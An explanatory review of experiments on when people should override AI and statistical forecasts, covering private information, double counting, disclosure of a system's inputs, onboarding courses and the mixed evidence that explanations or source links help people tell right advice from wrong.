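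People probably didn't reduce their error by 34% just by trusting the system more or less overall. In the two-product example, averaging gives a mean error of 36, and so does any other constant weight on the system between 0 and 92%, because any gain on one product is lost on the other. The mean falls only if the person treats the two products differently. Real participants' first guesses were presumably better than guessing 250 for every product, so a change in overall trust may have helped them a little, but it is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

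An older experiment is less encouraging. Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, tested three ways to help people adjust statistical forecasts for special events. Asking for an adjustment instead of a revised forecast worked less well than making people explicitly request a change or making them record a reason for it.

One possible explanation is that asking for an adjustment does not by itself limit what people base it on. Someone who already has 250 in mind can subtract the system's 211 and answer +39. Adding that to the system's forecast gives 250 again, with every error in the original guess. The question Ibrahim and colleagues propose is narrower because it asks only about information the system doesn't use, but it still depends on people answering it as asked.

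### Requiring a request or a reason

Goodwin's two more successful methods both improved accuracy, and both made changing the statistical forecast slightly harder. One made the forecast the default, so people had to say they wanted to change it before they could. The other required them to write down their reason for each change.

Having to give reasons also seems to have helped people tell useful adjustments from unnecessary ones. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) report in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* that people who had to give reasons made significantly fewer unnecessary adjustments but were no less likely to make useful ones. If the requirement had merely discouraged people from adjusting, it would have reduced both. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" made unnecessary changes less common.

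The 2011 paper tested stronger measures on 130 students at the University of New South Wales, who forecast a product's demand for 41 months. Nine of those months had a sales promotion, which the statistical forecast did not account for. A message board announced each promotion and gave the estimated effects of similar past promotions. In seven other months it showed only rumours and managers' hunches, which were poor guides to demand.

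One group could not make small adjustments, which in practice are often responses to random movements in sales. Another group got a warning if they were about to change the forecast when there was no promotion, or leave it alone when there was one. They could press a button to ignore the warning. The table compares both groups with students who had no aid. The first three columns, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of forecasts that students ended up changing.

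| | Ordinary months | Rumour months | Promotion months | Average size of change | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 21% | 51% | 76% | 23% | 23.4% |
| Small changes banned | 15% | 39% | 61% | 31% | 27.1% |
| Warnings | 16% | 39% | 88% | 17% | 23.4% |

Banning small changes reduced good and bad adjustments alike, and it made forecasts less accurate. Students often got around the ban by making a bigger change. In rumour months they did this two-thirds of the time after the system blocked a small change, and 79% of these bigger changes failed to improve the forecast.

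Warnings improved students' choice of when to adjust, but their average error was the same as with no aid. Leaving the statistical forecast alone in every month would have given a slightly lower error, 22.4%. The warned students adjusted in more of the promotion months, but they also made smaller changes, which may be why this did not reduce their error.

Many students also ignored the warnings. In ordinary months, those who saw one still made the change 77% of the time. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that a short warning has less influence than a colourful rumour. Asking for written reasons could run into the same problem, since people can easily give a rumour as their reason. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin contrast a gut feeling that a forecast looks wrong with knowing that it takes no account of next month's promotion. People could enter either on a form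 that asks only for a reason. Asking what the forecast has left out would be more useful, and is close to the private information question.

In a 1998 experiment described in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), however, business students made good use of correct rumours and quickly recognised incorrect ones. After incorrect rumours, they briefly gave too little weight to correct ones.

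### Counting the same fact twice

People can name a good private information adjustment only if they know what the system already uses. In the demand example, the system's forecast of 211 already includes 80 units for A. Someone who thinks the system ignores A might add 80 for A as well as 60 for B. Their forecast would be 351, which is 65 units too high, an error almost as large as the 75 units from ignoring B.

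*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists this kind of double counting as a cause of harmful adjustments. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment seem to have made a similar mistake by treating the AI's reading of an image as independent of their own. Asking them for an adjustment might not have helped. A radiologist who raises the AI's probability because of a shadow on the X-ray may believe that the AI missed it. The patient's clinical history is a safer basis for an adjustment, because the AI in that experiment did not use it.

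Double counting can happen even when everyone knows exactly what the system uses. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, who studied forecasts passed from one person to another, point out that people in many organisations receive forecasts that someone else has already adjusted. Suppose a merchant adds 60 to the forecast of 211 because of a supplier's remark, and a planner who heard the same remark adds another 60. The forecast is now 331, which is 45 too high, although either adjustment alone would have improved it. A record of earlier changes and the reasons for them would help here, so written reasons may be useful to the next person as well as the writer.

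The obvious remedy for the first problem is to tell people which inputs the system uses. Another is to ask a second question and work out the overlap from the answers. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) does this for groups of human forecasters, who tend to give too much weight as a group to facts that all of them know. Each person makes a forecast and also guesses the average forecast of the others. The estimate is then

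3f − 2g,

where f is the average forecast and g is the average guess about the others.

If the forecasts average 250 and the guesses about other people's forecasts average 230, the estimate is 290. People who expect others' forecasts to be lower than their own probably have favourable information that they think the others lack, so the formula raises the estimate above the average forecast. The formula doesn't apply directly to one person working with an AI system, but it shows that a second question can reveal what people think is common knowledge.

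### Judging the size of the effect

Someone who knows what the system has left out still has to decide how much that information matters. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews a study by Lim and O'Connor in which people forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Some received temperature data as well as a statistical forecast. They responded more to the temperature when it was a better predictor, so they had some sense of its value.

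Breaking the judgement into smaller questions can make people's adjustments more accurate, as it did in a study by Webby and colleagues cited in *Forecasting*. If a product has a promotion and a public holiday in the same month, for example, a planner could estimate the two effects separately and add them up.

In a patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), the user tells the system about an event, and the system estimates its effect and adjusts the forecast. This would remove the person's random error in judging the size of the effect, which an ordinary private information adjustment leaves in place. It should work best for kinds of events that have happened before, such as promotions. For a supplier's remark about a new part, the system may have no comparable cases, and the merchant's rough +60 could be the best estimate available.

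### Exaggerating to keep control

People may also name a larger adjustment than they believe in if they expect someone to reduce it. *Judgmental Interventions and Behavioral Change* (Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos, 2023) tested this in a laboratory. Earlier research had shown that a simple average of the software's forecast and the expert's adjusted forecast, which halves the expert's adjustment, can be more accurate than the expert's forecast alone. When participants learned that their forecasts would be averaged this way, they made larger adjustments. Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos interpret this as an attempt to keep ownership of the final forecast.

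Someone who wants to raise the forecast from 211 to 271, and expects the company to halve their adjustment, can ask for +120. If everyone did this, the halving would have no effect, and the company would not gain the accuracy it hoped for.

An algorithm that learns from past answers can correct for any consistent habit, including exaggeration. If a merchant always doubles their adjustments, it can learn to halve them. But people may start exaggerating only after they find out how the algorithm treats their answers, and weights based on their earlier, honest answers would then be wrong. Some will also exaggerate more than others, and an algorithm that uses one weight for everybody will treat that variation as random error.

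A company could reduce the incentive by scoring people on the adjustment they named, before any halving. The merchant who asked for +120 would then be scored on a forecast of 331, which is 45 too high, whereas an honest +60 would have been only 15 too low. This would work only for people who care more about their score than about controlling the final number.

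## Telling people which information the system uses

A merchant has to know what information the system uses to judge how far a forecast should change because of what the system leaves out. A company can list the inputs without showing how the system combines them, which is known as feature transparency. It can also describe the training data, the formula that turns inputs into a recommendation, or the kinds of case in which the system often fails. People can learn any of this before they see their first case. The list of inputs bears most directly on the value of an override, because people can use it to see which of their information the system lacks.

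### One added sentence

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested this in the second experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Their 521 participants did the demand task described earlier, in which people see two facts about each product, A and B, but the system has only A. The researchers added one sentence to some participants' instructions, which said that the system used only Feature A but did not explain how the system turned A into a forecast.

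Prediction error fell by 25%. People who had read the sentence gave the system more weight when B mattered little and less weight when B mattered a lot. If the sentence had only made them trust the system less, they would have given it less weight in both cases. The change therefore reflects a better ability to distinguish when to rely on the system.

People can benefit from the sentence without judging B's effect accurately. In the earlier two-product example, the right adjustment is to add 0.75 units of demand to the system's forecast for each unit of B. Someone who adds only 0.5 is off by 13 units on average, compared with 36 for someone who averages.

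Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried adding a sentence about the system's training data, but it did not improve discrimination. A likely reason is that such a sentence applies equally to every product, so it can change how much people trust the system but can't show them which forecasts to doubt. Information about training data should be more useful when some cases clearly differ from that data. For example, a merchant who learns that a system was trained only on established car parts has good reason to doubt its forecasts for new ones.

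### When several facts are missing

The demand task is about as favourable to feature transparency as a task can be, because the only private fact appears on the screen as a number. In real jobs, people often don't know what information the system has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which child-welfare hotline staff said they were unsure what information their risk tool used and wanted more help understanding it.

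Their own experiment comes closest to a counterexample. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, with help from a model that lacked some of the facts shown on screen. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. Some participants were told during practice that the model lacked information. Others were told this and also saw reminders during the test that named the missing facts for each house.

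The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. Among participants who had spent little time browsing homes for sale, hearing about the missing information only during practice made predictions worse. The reminders reduced that harm.

One explanation is that people who learn that something is missing have a reason to doubt the system but still don't know how far to depart from its estimate. If they give more weight to their own guess for every house, they are still using naive advice weighting. The missing facts also differed in how well they predicted price, so people had to judge the importance of several facts at once, which is harder for someone who rarely looks at houses. People may also have had little room to improve. With the model's help, they were more accurate than the model alone in every condition,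 including the one without prompts, so they were probably already using some of the missing facts.

### Showing the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people a model's whole formula, which gives them more information than a list of its inputs. Across four experiments, 3,800 people predicted apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a simple model.

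Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions. In the first three experiments, some people had a model that used only two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others had one that used all eight. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while the rest saw only the predictions. Because these were the same, any difference in behaviour among people who had a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

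Most of the apartments were ordinary. For these, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The last apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the formula's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for two bathrooms that few buyers would want. The table shows how seeing the formula affected people's ability to correct its price for this apartment.

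| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| Second | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Smaller corrections |
| Third | 1,000 | People made their own predictions before they met the model | No clear difference |
| Fourth | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

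Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The last two experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people had already looked at every apartment without seeing a formula. In the fourth, the warning pointed out the odd combination of rooms, and people corrected more whether or not they could see the formula. The problem may also occur only when the error is fairly extreme. In the first two experiments, seeing the formula had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's price for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

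These results don't contradict the demand experiment, because the first two experiments measured the effect of adding a formula, which takes much more effort to read than one sentence. Before starting, everyone who had a model answered a question about how many inputs it used, whether or not they would see the formula. The model also made a different kind of mistake. It overpriced the apartment because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and the eight-input model did this despite having both numbers. A list of inputs can show people that the system lacks a fact, but not that it uses an available fact badly.

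However, the two-input model did not use the number of bedrooms, and people using it were not noticeably better at catching the error. Knowing that a system ignores the number of bedrooms helps only if the person also notices that this apartment has an unusual number of them.

The same experiments also show a risk in feature transparency. The two-input model ignored six facts that everyone could see, yet it was almost as accurate as the eight-input model, so those facts added very little for ordinary apartments. Someone who learns that the model ignores the distance to the subway may adjust its predicted price to account for that distance, which would usually make the prediction worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people might have viewed the two-input model differently if they had known that the other six facts would not improve it. A list of inputs would be safer with a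 note on how much the important omissions affect accuracy, where anyone has measured this.

### Where the system tends to fail

A company that knows its system often errs in certain kinds of cases can tell people so directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Participants worked alone, with a simulated AI, or with the same AI and warnings about where it often erred.

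Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. One warning was that the AI was only 20% accurate for that type of review.

In the review task, each review was either genuine or fake, so when the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer whenever a warning appeared would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for the AI alone. Participants who saw the warnings scored lower on average than the AI alone, and did not do significantly better on the reviews that carried a warning. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know how to use the information.

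Warnings worked better for one pair of birds, the red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People who used the AI without warnings did worse on these than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. Adding warnings eliminated this gap. The warnings identified the two species the AI confused, so anyone who doubted its answer also had a good idea of the right one. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and the warnings made no significant difference.

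Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent benefit on the ordinary items, where they believe warnings about the weak groups made people more willing to follow the AI. That would mean the warnings helped people judge when to rely on it, but the evidence is weak. On ordinary items, people with warnings did significantly better than people with no AI, but so did people who had the AI without warnings. In overall accuracy, the only significant differences were between people who had the AI with warnings and people who had no AI. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

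Warning people about a system's weak spots can help them while developers work on a fix. Fixing the weak spots would seem better, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that the necessary training data can be expensive and that fixing one failure can cause others.

### Teaching people when to rely on it

People might use such information better if they practised with it first. In an early test, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), people worked through chosen examples and figured out for themselves where an AI went wrong. About half identified the right kind of case, and those people's performance improved.

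The next step was to give the other half the answer in words. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this automatically. It uses records of how people decide alone and when they rely on the AI to search for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a description of each group. The program refines the description by looking for cases outside the group that fit it and cases inside the group that don't. One description began as "highways at night" and ended as "clear, uncongested highways at night".

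Participants then took a short course with one lesson per group. In each lesson, they judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the description along with advice to use or ignore the AI in such cases. At the end, they repeated any lessons they got wrong.

In the main test, people judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The table shows the results, with about 50 people in each group.

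| | Accuracy | How often people chose to use the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | |
| People alone | 78.5% | |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| With the AI, after the course | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| With the AI, after a simpler course without descriptions | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| With the AI and live advice on when to use it, no course | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| With the AI, after the course and with live advice | 79.9% | 66.5% |

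Only the full course on its own significantly improved accuracy compared with having the AI without training (p = 0.042). The course also made people use the AI more, but that alone can't explain the gain, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. Someone who used the AI's answer in randomly chosen cases would score about 79% however often they did so. To reach 82.6%, people must have become better at choosing when to use the AI or at spotting traffic lights. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the simpler course also gave feedback on examples, and the 2.2-point difference between the courses could be due to chance.

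Everyone in this experiment, whether or not they took the course, first saw a card listing the AI's input, training data, average accuracy and accuracy on several kinds of image. The experiment therefore measured what the course added to the card, but the card's own effect is unknown.

In a second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They got 75.0% right without the course and 74.4% with it. With live advice but no course, they got 69.8% right, which was not a statistically significant drop, and took about six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanations often contained expressions of uncertainty, so people may already have known when to doubt it.

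Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the course had failed with a language model. They first checked whether the model's errors formed patterns, and found that they did. They sorted school mathematics problems by the skill required and marked any skill on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so there was less to teach about the better model.

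Finding the patterns automatically was harder. Methods that simply asked a language model to describe the failures sometimes came close to the known patterns. The method from the 2023 course did not, so participants in that course may have learned poor descriptions.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues tested whether people could predict when the model would be wrong, rather than scoring only the final answers. Teaching people the failure patterns helped them make these predictions, although it had not improved the accuracy of people working with the model.

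Both results can be true because a person deciding whether to override a system needs to know whether they have a better alternative, as well as where the system is weak. Suppose a model is right on two-thirds of the questions in a group marked as one of its weak spots, and a person alone would get 52.8% right, as the participants in the exam experiment did on average. The person should still accept the model's answers, because ignoring them would lose about 14 correct answers per hundred questions. The warning becomes useful when the person has a better alternative, such as a calculator or a colleague who knows the subject.

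### When nobody can list the inputs

A demand model may have a dozen inputs, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and nobody can say which parts of it influence a particular answer. A company can still list what it gave the model for a particular case, such as a patient's record and two test results. It can also tell people what the model could not have had. Holstein and colleagues give examples of things people perceive directly, such as a patient's emotional state or a student's body language. If the model receives only the written record, a doctor can be fairly confident that it lacks whatever the record leaves out.

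It is harder to tell people which general knowledge a system uses. A planner may raise a language model's sales forecast because of a public holiday that the forecast already accounts for, and so count the holiday twice. The planner could mention the holiday to the model and see whether the forecast changes. A large change suggests that the original forecast left the holiday out. If the forecast stays the same, the planner can't tell whether the model had already included the holiday or is ignoring it.

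Past decisions can reveal private information without any list. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes looking at cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and testing whether an expert can. Suppose a system forecasts sales of 211 for each of 60 products, and a merchant raises the forecast for 30 of them. If those 30 sell 250 on average and the others 210, the merchant knows something that the forecasts don't reflect. But the merchant might only be reading the same data better, because products with the same forecast can have different inputs. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare products whose inputs the algorithm also can't tell apart.

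This test needs recorded outcomes and many similar cases, so it suits sales forecasts better than one-off questions to a chatbot. It also doesn't show which fact the merchant used. A company could use the test to learn which merchants' changes to take seriously and for which products, but a merchant deciding about the next product would still have to work out what the system is missing.

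## Explaining the reasoning behind a recommendation

An explanation describes what led the system to a particular recommendation, whereas a list of inputs is the same for every case. A loan officer might learn from an explanation that the system recommended refusing an applicant mainly because of two missed payments.

Experiments have found problems with every step of the argument for explanations, though each step sounds plausible. The argument is roughly that an explanation reveals how the system reached its answer, so if the answer is wrong, the mistake will show in the reasoning. People will check the reasoning and notice the mistake, so they will override wrong recommendations and accept right ones.

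### Highlights, contribution scores and written reasons

The simplest explanations highlight the parts of a case that most affected the system's output, such as the words that made it classify a review as positive. Others give each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the system's prediction. The best-known way to calculate these scores is SHAP, which uses a formula the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

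Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and garage size. The model's average prediction for one large house with a double garage depends on which of these two facts its input includes.

| What the model knows | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | $200,000 |
| Floor area only | $230,000 |
| Garage only | $210,000 |
| Both | $260,000 |

Floor area adds $30,000 to the prediction if it is included first and $50,000 if it is included after the garage, so its SHAP score is the average, $40,000. The garage adds $10,000 if it is included first and $30,000 if it is included second, so its score is $20,000. The two scores add up to $60,000, the amount by which this prediction exceeds the average prediction. Six inputs can be included in 720 different orders, and software often averages over a sample of them.

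The $40,000 describes how the model used the floor area. It isn't evidence that buyers would pay that much more for the space, and someone deciding whether to override the prediction needs to know what buyers would pay.

Language models can also give their reasons in ordinary sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes these written rationales from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer.

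### Is the account accurate?

Many explanations are approximations. LIME, a common method for highlighting text, fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a single case, and the simple model can misrepresent the complicated one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's written explanation gives reasons why its answer would be correct, but the model may have reached the answer another way. Sun warns that an inaccurate explanation can make people too confident in a model or hide the ways it fails.

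But more accurate explanations would not be enough. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's exact formula often corrected its worst mistake less than people who did not. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, an accurate account of the system's reasoning matters less than a way to check its answer. For example, someone may guess the solution to a puzzle and work out a proof afterwards. The proof does not show how they found the solution, but anyone can use it to check the solution.

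### Wrong answers with sensible reasons

Fok and Weld describe an AI system that wrongly classifies a film review as positive. It highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but not the disappointment the reviewer expresses later. To catch the mistake, a person has to read the whole review, which is the task the system was supposed to help with.

A system can also give a bad reason for a right answer, so an odd explanation is not always a good reason to override. If a system is right 80% of the time, the break-even rule favors overriding on the basis of an odd explanation only if such explanations are more than four times as common with wrong answers as with right ones.

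Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations that give people an obvious reason for suspicion. Each of their 600 participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. A third saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw highlights from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw the recommendation with highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband", but also words such as "dance". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone saw the same recommendations.

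In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that people who saw gender-related highlights overrode the AI more often than those who saw job-related ones, by 4.5 percentage points, but their decisions were no more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gender-related ones, differences that could easily be due to chance.

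The choice of biographies makes this a good test of whether people can tell the AI's correct recommendations from its mistakes. In 12 of the 14, the AI's recommendation matched a stereotype by classifying a woman as a teacher or a man as a professor. Six of these 12 recommendations were right, so someone who overrode them all would do as well as someone who followed them all. The gender-related highlights gave people a reason to distrust the model in general but did not help them find its mistakes.

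The participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it most fair overrode 31%. The ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides was about the same however fair they thought the AI was.

The extra overrides changed how errors were divided between men and women. Without highlights, participants wrongly classified 41.3% of the female professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male ones. Gender-related highlights cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7, while job-related highlights widened it. An employer might want the smaller gap for its own sake, but the gender-related highlights achieved it by shifting errors between men and women rather than by helping participants catch more errors.

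Outside this experiment, a model that relies on pronouns might well be less accurate than one that relies on job-related words, and general distrust of the model would then be useful. But people could get that benefit from a single warning about the model, without an explanation of each recommendation.

### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation that exposes a mistake helps only if someone reads it carefully. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the alternatives of accepting the advice or doing the task alone.

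The experiment tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of them correct. An AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 units to a participant, who can always solve the maze with enough effort. Solving a small maze takes effort worth 0.5 units, and solving a large one takes 3. Checking a highlighted route takes 0.5, and if the route is wrong, the participant must then solve the maze. The table shows each strategy's average value after subtracting the effort.

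| | Accept the answer | Solve the maze alone | Check the route, solve the maze if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted route | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Large maze, highlighted route | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Large maze, route in words (2 units to check) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

In the small maze, people can find the exit so easily that the highlighted route makes little difference. In the large maze, people without an explanation do best to accept the AI's answer, even though it is sometimes wrong. A highlighted route makes checking the answer easy enough to be worthwhile. A long list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes too much effort to check, so accepting the answer is again the best choice.

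The results broadly followed this pattern. In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted routes made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50, they reduced how often people followed wrong advice and raised accuracy. People seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. Four-fifths of the advice was good, so general suspicion would probably have lowered their accuracy. In later experiments, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanations took less effort to check, and also when a correct answer paid more.

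The maze experiment is the best evidence that explanations help, but mistakes in a maze are unusually easy to spot. Anyone can see a line crossing a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with such a line. A judge who reads why an algorithm rated a defendant as risky has nothing comparable to look for, because nobody yet knows whether the defendant will turn up for trial.

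Fok and Weld see the same divide in earlier research. They sorted studies covering 29 tasks by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and looked at whether people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

| | Tasks | People with AI beat both |
|---|---|---|
| People could check the answer | 5 | 5 |
| People could not check the answer | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The five successes include mazes and trivia questions. For instance, a sentence from a reliable encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles a question about his birthplace. The clean split is reason for suspicion, though, because Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already public, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement.

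An explanation can also let people confirm a correct answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may still reach the exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them does little to show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each of the three.

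### More agreement, whether the system is right or wrong

In the early studies that seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one nutrition task, people got 46% right alone, the AI got 75%, and people with the AI and its explanations got 74%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have produced such a gain.

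Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions. Those who had the AI's help all saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw explanations.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

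Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than automatic ones, so the quality of the explanations does not seem to have been the problem. The law-school explanations, which came mostly from a preparation book, also did not raise accuracy. The book reviews were a partial exception, because when the AI was wrong about them, people with explanations were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were on ones that people found easy, so they may have learned to be wary of it.

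Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was relatively unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less certain half, so someone who disagreed with it at random would have lost more correct answers than they gained.

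In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. About half of the studies gave people explanations, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. An average over many tasks can hide a benefit in the few where people can easily check the answer, so this result is consistent with the maze experiments.

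A newer experiment shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without improving discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw a short written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or all of these. The table gives the results, including some rates calculated from the paper's counts.

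| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both, each verdict explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The last column shows what Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance. It rose by about five points from the first group to the last, even though people in the last group overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes. They did better overall because they followed more of the AI's advice, three-quarters of which was right. The discrimination score d′, where zero means no ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about 0.31 for the first group and about 0.38 for the last. With 60 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone would have done better by always following the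 AI, which would have given 75%.

Explanations alone account for only about two points of the rise. With and without the separate verdicts, people who saw explanations followed more right advice but overrode wrong advice about as often (38%, compared with 40% without explanations). These results are consistent with a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong, but Mishra and colleagues found no clear evidence of one.

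The separate verdicts had a more worrying effect. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether its two separate verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. But when people could see that the verdicts agreed, the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25%. Seeing a conflict made no difference. People may have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share mistakes. The radiologists who double-counted what they and the AI had seen in the same X-ray may have made a similar error.

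### Links and contradictions in written answers

People often ask language models factual questions, and the answers usually include reasons, even when nobody asked for them. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer such questions. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. Suppose a model's answer is that Paris has not hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but its explanation lists three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. A reader can tell something is wrong without knowing any Olympic history.

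In the experiment that followed, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Some answers were right and some were wrong, and each could come with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

| Added to the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
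| Explanation | People relied on them more | People relied on them more |
| Sources | People relied on them more, but by less than with an explanation | People relied on them less |

Only the sources improved discrimination. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a link lets people check an answer against something other than the model's own account. People given an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Explanations therefore made them more confident in the model's mistakes as well as in its correct answers.

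People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction. The evidence for this is weaker, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one. The contradictions also occurred naturally instead of being randomly assigned, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. And contradictions can't alert people to a wrong answer when its explanation is consistent.

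Kim and colleagues cite one study showing that AI search engines often link to pages that do not support the engines' answers, and another in which people rarely clicked on the links. Like explanations, links could therefore reassure people who never check them.

These experiments tested the reasons given with an answer, and a full chain of thought could be much longer. If effort discourages checking, as the maze experiments suggest, people would be less likely to check a full chain of thought unless a mistake stood out or the stakes were high.

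### Highlighting what the person has missed

Ordinary explanations aren't tailored to what the reader already knows. In the house-price example, SHAP attributes most of the prediction to floor area, but anyone pricing a house has probably considered that already. In their work on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues designed a version called ILIV-SHAP to show where the model's prediction adds to people's own judgement.

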